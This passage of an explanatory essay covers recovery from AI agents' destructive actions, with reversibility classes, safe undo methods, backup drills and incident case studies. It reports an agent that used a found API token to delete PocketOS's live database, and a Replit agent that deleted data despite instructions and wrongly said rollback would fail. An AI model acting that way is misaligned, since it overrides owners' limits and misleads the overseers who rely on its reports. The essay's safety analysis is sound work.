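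Rolling back can even repeat the damage. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice and then returns to a point before the payment. In DeltaBox, the restored program continues as though nothing had happened, so it may pay again. To prevent this, the shop can keep a payment record that the agent can't roll back, or give each payment a number that the bank will accept only once. AgentRewind reduces the risk for actions before the chosen point because it restores their results from a log instead of running them again. For actions after that point, the agent depends on its own note.

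An owner can deal with such actions before or after they happen. YoloFS acts beforehand to protect secrets. When a program tries to read the user's login key, YoloFS pauses the program, names the file and asks the user whether to allow it. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses. The rule applies to the file, not the wording of a command, so a script hidden inside another program triggers the same question. Another option is to hold outgoing messages for a while so the owner can cancel them.

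Afterwards, the owner can only compensate, by taking another action that makes up for the first. The shop can ask for a refund, send a correction or replace a leaked password. In Yan's example, an agent rents a server and then fails at a later step. Restoring the agent's files would leave the server running and the bill growing, so the system also has to send the provider a shutdown request. Someone must work out the opposite of each action in advance, and some actions have no opposite.

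Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from November, set out three conditions for restoring something exactly:

1. Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever needs to restore it can already do so without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An append-only store can meet the first condition, and suitable permissions can meet the second. The third depends on what happened outside the store. If an agent puts the wrong price on the shop's website, the owner can restore the old page in seconds, but a customer may already have ordered at the wrong price.

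Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort agents' actions into five "reversibility classes". The examples here are from the shop.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading the price list |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Placing an order that the supplier will cancel for a fixed fee |
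| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to an account |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recover it | Sending the customer list to a stranger |

They suggest letting an agent perform R0 and R1 actions without asking. It would ask before any other action, except R2 actions when the owner has approved a budget for them. If the system can't save a copy before an edit, the edit moves from R1 back to its original class. In their tests, that class was R4, and the system withheld the edit.

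Waghmare and Sufi's draft list covers 536 tools that agents can call, of which 203 have some effect. It puts 115 of these in R4 and only 31 in R1. These figures are rough, because the two compiled the list with help from AI, and Sufi, the only reviewer, mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 agreed with the list and 67 were more pessimistic. The list also counts tools regardless of how often agents use them, so it doesn't show that most of an agent's actions are irreversible.

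### Restoring without erasing later work

Restoring an earlier version of a file can itself destroy data if other people have kept working since that version was saved. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to reverse an agent's edit to a text file, trying each on four small files. The first restored the whole file to its state before the edit. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, then removes the agent's changes and keeps everyone else's.

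| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | File left for a person to decide | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work lost | File left for a person to decide | File left for a person to decide |

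Restoring the whole file always brought back the original contents, so it would have passed any test that checked only for those contents.

The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the obvious way to undo the agent's action was to delete the table. This returned the database to its state before the agent started, but it also deleted the new row. Waghmare and Sufi also tested a safer method for changes to single values, which restores the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote, and otherwise changes nothing. Suppose an agent wrongly changes a customer's number from one ending in 88 to one ending in 52. If the number still ends in 52, the shop can safely restore the original. If it now ends in 19, a clerk has changed it since, and someone should find out which number is right. In tests using SQLite, a small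 database program, the method reversed the agent's change when nobody else had touched the row and kept the later value when somebody had.

Git's usual command to undo the latest commit moves the branch back by one commit. In one test, a colleague had committed after the agent, so the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained in the folder. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this. In another test, the agent completed a merge of two branches and then undid its commit. This restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

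Waghmare and Sufi tested only two or four text samples per situation and chose the situations to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often an undo goes wrong. But a single failure is enough to show that an undo command needs conditions. People in the tests also edited one after another, so the tests didn't cover a colleague saving a file between the check and the restore. A program that checks and restores in separate steps can still overwrite the colleague's work in that case. A database can avoid this by checking and writing in one step.

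Staging systems face the same problem when the user commits. YoloFS replaces the file on disk with the agent's copy. If the owner corrected the price list while the agent was working on its copy, committing could overwrite the correction. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems.

A versioned store makes such mistakes less serious. In the file tests, the only saved copy dated from before the agent's edit, so it didn't include the colleague's later work. If the file had been in a versioned S3 bucket, the owner could have copied the old version into place and still retrieved what the colleague wrote.

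## How does recovery by design differ from recovery by luck?

An owner may recover deleted data because the storage system can reverse any deletion, or because one copy happened to survive. The restored files look the same either way, so one successful recovery is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

### One deletion or every deletion

A system is recoverable by design if, within a stated time, its owner can reverse every deletion the system can make. Let D be the set of those deletions and T the stated time, for example 24 hours.

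- By design: for every deletion in D, the owner has a restore that works within T.
- By luck: for the one deletion that occurred, a restore happened to exist.

An owner can check the first statement before giving an agent access to anything. The second becomes known only after a loss.

Suppose the shop kept no old versions and no backups, but a clerk copied the customer list to a laptop on Thursday. When the clean-up program deletes record 4117 on Friday, the owner can restore it from the laptop, though with the old phone number. If the program had deleted the record of a customer who joined on Friday morning, the owner could not have restored it, because the laptop copy was made the day before.

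One successful recovery gives very little information about the failure rate. Even if 95% of restores failed, a single attempt would still have a 5% chance of succeeding, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%.

An agent can often delete more than the owner expects. With a shop's database password, it can delete a record, empty a table or remove every table at once. If it also finds a credential for the hosting account, it can delete the disk that holds the database. Each of these deletions may need a different restore procedure, so withholding a credential makes recovery easier to guarantee.

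### Five tests

A successful restore depends on five conditions. A copy of the old contents has to exist, survive the deletion and still be there when someone notices the loss. The owner then has to be able to start the restore, and it has to finish in time.

| Test | How the shop could fail it |
|---|---|
| The store always keeps the old contents | Nightly backups miss a customer whom a clerk adds and a program deletes on the same day |
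| The deleter can't reach them | The clean-up program's credential includes the purge permission |
| They last long enough | The store purges old versions after 7 days, and the owner notices after 10 |
| The owner can restore them without anyone's favour | Only the hosting company's staff can reach the copy |
| Someone has rehearsed the restore | The backup file turns out to be empty |

Two of these match Waghmare and Sufi's conditions that the earlier state is recorded and can be restored without another person's help. Separate credentials and retention locks prevent the deleter from erasing old contents, and the retention window must be longer than the delay before a restore starts.

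A favour here means help that someone could refuse, such as a restore by a support team that has never promised to restore anything. A restore button on a provider's website isn't a favour, even though the provider's computers do the work, because it works for any customer who presses it.

### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database, which was hosted on Railway. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When some login details didn't match, it deleted a volume, Railway's term for a virtual disk, to fix the problem.

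To do this, the agent needed an API token, a password that lets a program send commands to a service. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single "volumeDelete" command, and the database was gone within nine seconds. Railway kept volumes for 48 hours if they were deleted through its website, but erased them immediately if they were deleted through its API.

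The volume's backups seemed to be gone too. According to the Railway documentation that Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

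Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he and Crane got in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). According to Railway's explanation, reported by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of events such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's command had also made the customer's backups look unavailable on the website.

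Railway deliberately kept off-site copies to recover from its own disasters, but it had not offered customers a way to use them after a mistaken deletion. Crane didn't know about the copies and couldn't start a restore himself, so his recovery depended on Railway doing him a favour. He also had no stated recovery time to plan around, and he waited more than a day for the restore to begin, though it then took only 30 minutes.

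### Did PocketOS get everything back?

Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back with "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full". But the OECD's incident database lists "significant data loss" in its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

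The OECD's summary is AI-generated and doesn't mention the recovery. Crane reported three months of missing bookings before Railway restored the data, and he later confirmed the recovery. The evidence therefore better supports a full or nearly full restoration. But none of these sources gives the age of the restored copy. If it was a daily backup, it would have lacked the bookings made between that backup and the deletion.

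It is also unclear which copy Railway used, because Cooper mentioned both customers' own backups and disaster backups. If PocketOS's own backups were intact and only looked unavailable, the company was better protected than Crane thought, but he still couldn't use those backups.

### A customer who made the same call 11 days earlier

On 13 April, another Railway customer sent the same command and deleted the wrong volume, which held live data. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) explains that two volumes were attached at the same place, which stopped the database from starting, and asks whether Railway had a copy from before the deletion. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website. The reply didn't mention disaster backups.

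The thread is now marked "solved" only because Railway's software closed it after a period of inactivity. The customer had also posted the question in a second thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, and marked that one solved although it had no replies, perhaps because the employee had asked the customer to avoid duplicate threads. Neither thread records a recovery, and nothing public shows whether Railway helped privately.

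If Railway kept disaster backups of every volume, as Abdelwahab's account implies, it should have had one of this volume too. The two customers sent Railway the same command but got different answers, perhaps because this copy was missing or too old, or because the employee didn't know about it or wasn't allowed to offer it.

Publicity may explain the difference. By the end of April, Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. Crane said that Cooper stepped in as soon as he found out, which is believable, but not every customer can count on a restore that depends on the chief executive hearing about the problem.

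### What Railway's 48-hour delay covers

After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its API to keep deleted volumes for 48 hours, as its website already did, and also delayed the deletion of the volumes' backups. According to a reply in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, the owner receives an email with a link that restores the volume. The owner can therefore restore it without asking for a favour, and can learn of the deletion from the email if they read it in time.

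Two days is a short window, though. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on a Friday, the window closes at 17:00 on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Someone will usually notice a missing live database in that time, but not a missing old archive that nobody opens for weeks.

The 48-hour delay also covers only deleted volumes, not wiped ones. A customer who replaced a volume in May learned this from a reply in muckenhammer-create (2026), *Production Data Loss*. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups.

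A command sent to the database can destroy all its data without touching the volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing a firm's bookings and financial records this way. The customer cited the PocketOS rescue and asked for the same check of the disaster backups. The reply pinned as the solution was that the same safeguards didn't apply, because PocketOS had lost a volume, whereas here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. The customer began trying to rebuild the data from the database's own log, and remarked that Railway's article had arguably suggested more protection than existed.

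In September, a customer whose tables had become empty asked whether Railway kept any hidden copy. Railway's support bot replied in pernorrgren's thread, *Volume data loss*, that Railway couldn't recover data lost this way unless the customer had already switched on backups.

Railway sells protection against such commands. Its guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a continuous archive that can restore a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. The customer has to switch it on beforehand, because it can't recover anything from before its first backup. To protect against the deletion of a whole volume or project, the guide recommends regular exports to separate storage, either a bucket on Railway or a store with another provider. Another provider is safer, because an agent with a token for the whole Railway account might be able to delete the bucket too.

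### GitLab's six-hour-old snapshot

GitLab, which hosts programmers' code, lost its main database in 2017 through a human mistake. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) traces the events back to heavy load on the database. Part of the load came from an automated job deleting a GitLab employee's account and data, because a troll had reported the employee for abuse and staff had overlooked whose account it was. The load stopped changes from being copied to a second database server. While trying to restart the copying, an engineer meant to empty the database directory on the second server but emptied the one on the main server. By the time the engineer stopped the command, a second or two later, only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained.

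The engineers then looked for a copy to restore.

| Copy | What they found |
|---|---|
| Second database server | An engineer had already wiped it to restart the copying |
| Daily export to S3 | The bucket was empty, because the export program was the wrong version and stopped with an error |
| Azure disk snapshots | Nobody had switched them on for the database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the staging environment | It worked, but was almost 24 hours old |
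| Extra snapshot for the staging environment | It worked, and was about six hours old |

The extra snapshot existed because an engineer wanted fresh data for an unrelated test. GitLab (2017) said in its first report on the incident that he "happened to run one manually". Without it, GitLab would have lost almost a day of changes instead of six hours. GitLab still lost changes to about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the staging environment used cheap, slow disks.

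GitLab passed some of the tests. The mistaken command could not reach the snapshots, the engineer noticed the deletion within seconds, and GitLab's staff could restore the data themselves. But the snapshots missed everything since 17:20, and GitLab did not routinely rehearse restores. According to the postmortem, nobody was responsible for testing the backups. The export program sent an email each time it failed, but the receiving mail system rejected those emails because they lacked the required authentication. According to GitLab's first report, a tool may also have removed the older exports while no new ones were arriving.

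### Replit and the lost television season

In July 2025, an AI agent from the company Replit deleted a live database that contained data on more than 1,200 executives. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had been testing the agent and had told it to make no changes. According to Fortune, the agent told Lemkin that rolling the database back wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

Lemkin could restore the data, but he first had to doubt what the agent had told him. He later said he would now challenge such a statement. A rehearsal beforehand would have shown him that the restore worked. An owner who relies on an agent's report instead of testing a restore could also make a more dangerous mistake, which is to believe a false assurance that backups exist and allow a risky change.

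In October 2026, the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, disappeared weeks before its premiere. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. The broadcaster, TV4, first spoke of a technical fault. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4's programme director then denied that an AI agent had acted independently, and TV4 later said its investigation had found that the cause was a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

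The agent's role is therefore disputed, but the programme director also said that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Editors can rebuild the season from the original footage, which survived. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* and other outlets reported that they have to repeat several hundred days of work and that the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027. A rehearsed restore would probably have exposed the faulty backup before the edit was deleted, whoever deleted it.

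### How much 30 successful drills prove

Railway's guide begins by saying that a backup nobody has restored is unverified. It suggests loading an export into a spare database, comparing its row count with the live one's, checking some recent entries and then deleting the spare. The owner should note how long the restore took and how old the export was, which are the real recovery time and recovery point.

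The first drill is the most valuable. GitLab's exports failed because of a permanent fault, so a single attempt to restore one would have revealed the problem. Drills are much less good at ruling out faults that appear only now and then. If each restore fails independently with probability p, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

After thirty drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, or nearly one restore in ten, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 consecutive drills without a failure, which would take almost 25 years with monthly drills but ten months with automated daily ones. GitLab listed automated restore tests among its planned improvements after the outage.

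The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble a real emergency. The guide's example loads the export into a spare database on the same server as the live one, so it doesn't test whether the export can be restored if that server is gone. An owner who keeps exports in case an agent deletes the whole project should sometimes restore one on a new server, using only the credentials that would survive the deletion. Comparing row counts with the live database can also miss deletions. If an agent deleted 50 customers before the export, both databases lack them and the counts match.

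Drills can settle questions that documentation leaves open. One Railway page says restoring an old backup removes newer ones, while another says the newer ones remain on the previous volume. The pages may differ only because Railway changed the product. An owner who restores the wrong backup needs to know whether the newer ones still exist, and trying a restore on a test database would show this.

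### Why five backups can fail together

GitLab counted five backup or replication techniques and said that none was working reliably or had been set up in the first place. With five separate methods, this looks like extraordinary bad luck. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. But the methods weren't independent. Nobody was responsible for testing any of them, and the team had left the Azure snapshots off because it assumed that the other methods were enough.

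Suppose a shared cause disables all five backups with probability c, and that otherwise each fails for its own reasons with probability q. To keep each backup's overall failure rate at 10%, q has to satisfy c + (1 − c)q = 0.1. The chance that all five fail is then

P = c + (1 − c)q⁵

| Chance of a shared cause (c) | Each backup's own failure rate (q) | Chance that all five fail (P) |
|---|---|---|
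| 0 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | About 1 in 990 |
| 1% | 9.1% | About 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 5.3% | About 1 in 20 |

Even a one in 1,000 chance of a shared cause of failure makes total failure about 100 times as likely. Once a shared cause accounts for most of the risk, adding backups of the same kind barely reduces it. If c, the chance of a shared cause, is 1%, a sixth backup would reduce the risk of total failure from 1.0006% to about 1.0001%. The owner would gain far more by finding out what the existing backups have in common.

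Backup copies can fail together if they share a credential that can delete them all, a provider, backup software or a person in charge. At Railway, one command removed the database and made its backups look unavailable, so to Crane both appeared lost. UniSuper's two copies shared a private cloud. A second copy adds the most protection when it uses different software and credentials and a different person checks it.

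### Why lucky recoveries can make people careless

People may draw the wrong lesson from a recovery that depended on chance. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. Managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer, although the statistical risk hasn't changed. A company that recovers its database from a forgotten copy could similarly conclude that its backups work.

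Near misses don't always have this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as events that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. It studies hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs, and explains why some kinds of near miss lead to complacency and others to action. Neither paper is about lost data, so applying the findings to backups takes some caution.

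Railway's behaviour does not fit the simple version of the theory well. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April apparently suffered a real loss, yet the API continued to delete volumes immediately. Railway changed this after the PocketOS incident, even though it recovered the data that time. For the company, the earlier loss was one support request about a command that worked as documented. The public attention to the PocketOS incident probably made the danger hard to dismiss.

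Google's *Example Postmortem*, a report on an invented failure of a search service for Shakespeare's works, gives engineers a way to record luck. Alongside sections on what went well and what went wrong, it has one headed "Where we got lucky", which is for near misses, according to a footnote. In the example, users are searching for a newly discovered sonnet that the service doesn't have, and a mailing list of enthusiasts happens to have a copy.

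A report on a recovery can go one step further and pair each piece of luck with a change that would make it unnecessary.

| Where they got lucky | What would replace the luck |
|---|---|
| GitLab: an engineer took an extra snapshot six hours earlier | Frequent automatic snapshots (GitLab moved to hourly ones) |
| PocketOS: Railway had copies and its chief executive stepped in | A restore that any customer can start, within a published time |
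| Replit: Lemkin tried a restore that the agent had ruled out | A restore that the owner has already rehearsed |

### Does every guarantee depend on luck in the end?

Someone could object that recovery by design and recovery by luck differ only in degree. A copy with a second provider helps only if that provider stays in business, a retention lock works only if its software has no serious bug, and a recovery drill is useful only if later backups resemble the one tested. GitLab's engineers also thought they had designed a way to recover, but it failed on the night they needed it.

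No store can guarantee recovery under all circumstances, but an owner who designs for recovery can write down in advance the assumptions it depends on, test them, and watch for failures. GitLab wrongly assumed that its exports worked, and could have discovered the error before it needed them by opening the S3 bucket. Crane, by contrast, couldn't have tested Railway's disaster backups before the deletion, because he didn't know they existed and had no way to use them.

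An independent copy helps even when the faulty assumption is one nobody thought to list, as with the blank setting that led Google's system to delete UniSuper's private cloud. This is because an unexpected fault in one system is unlikely to occur in a different one at the same time.

The owner should also state the guarantee's limits. The shop's might read: "If a program or agent deletes data, the owner can restore it within 24 hours, provided that someone notices the deletion within 30 days and our account with the second provider still works." This is narrower than a claim that the data is safe, but an employee can check each part. Writing the guarantee down also makes it easier to see that it will no longer hold if the shop gives an agent the password to the second provider.

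Monitoring also depends on assumptions, as GitLab's rejected emails showed. An alarm is safer if it goes off when no successful backup has been reported for a set time. After the outage, GitLab put the state of its exports on a public web page. Ten days later, the page showed that the newest export was three days old, because engineers had suspended the exports while they rebuilt the second database server. Unlike the earlier gap in the backups, this one was visible to everyone, and GitLab was taking hourly snapshots in the meantime.
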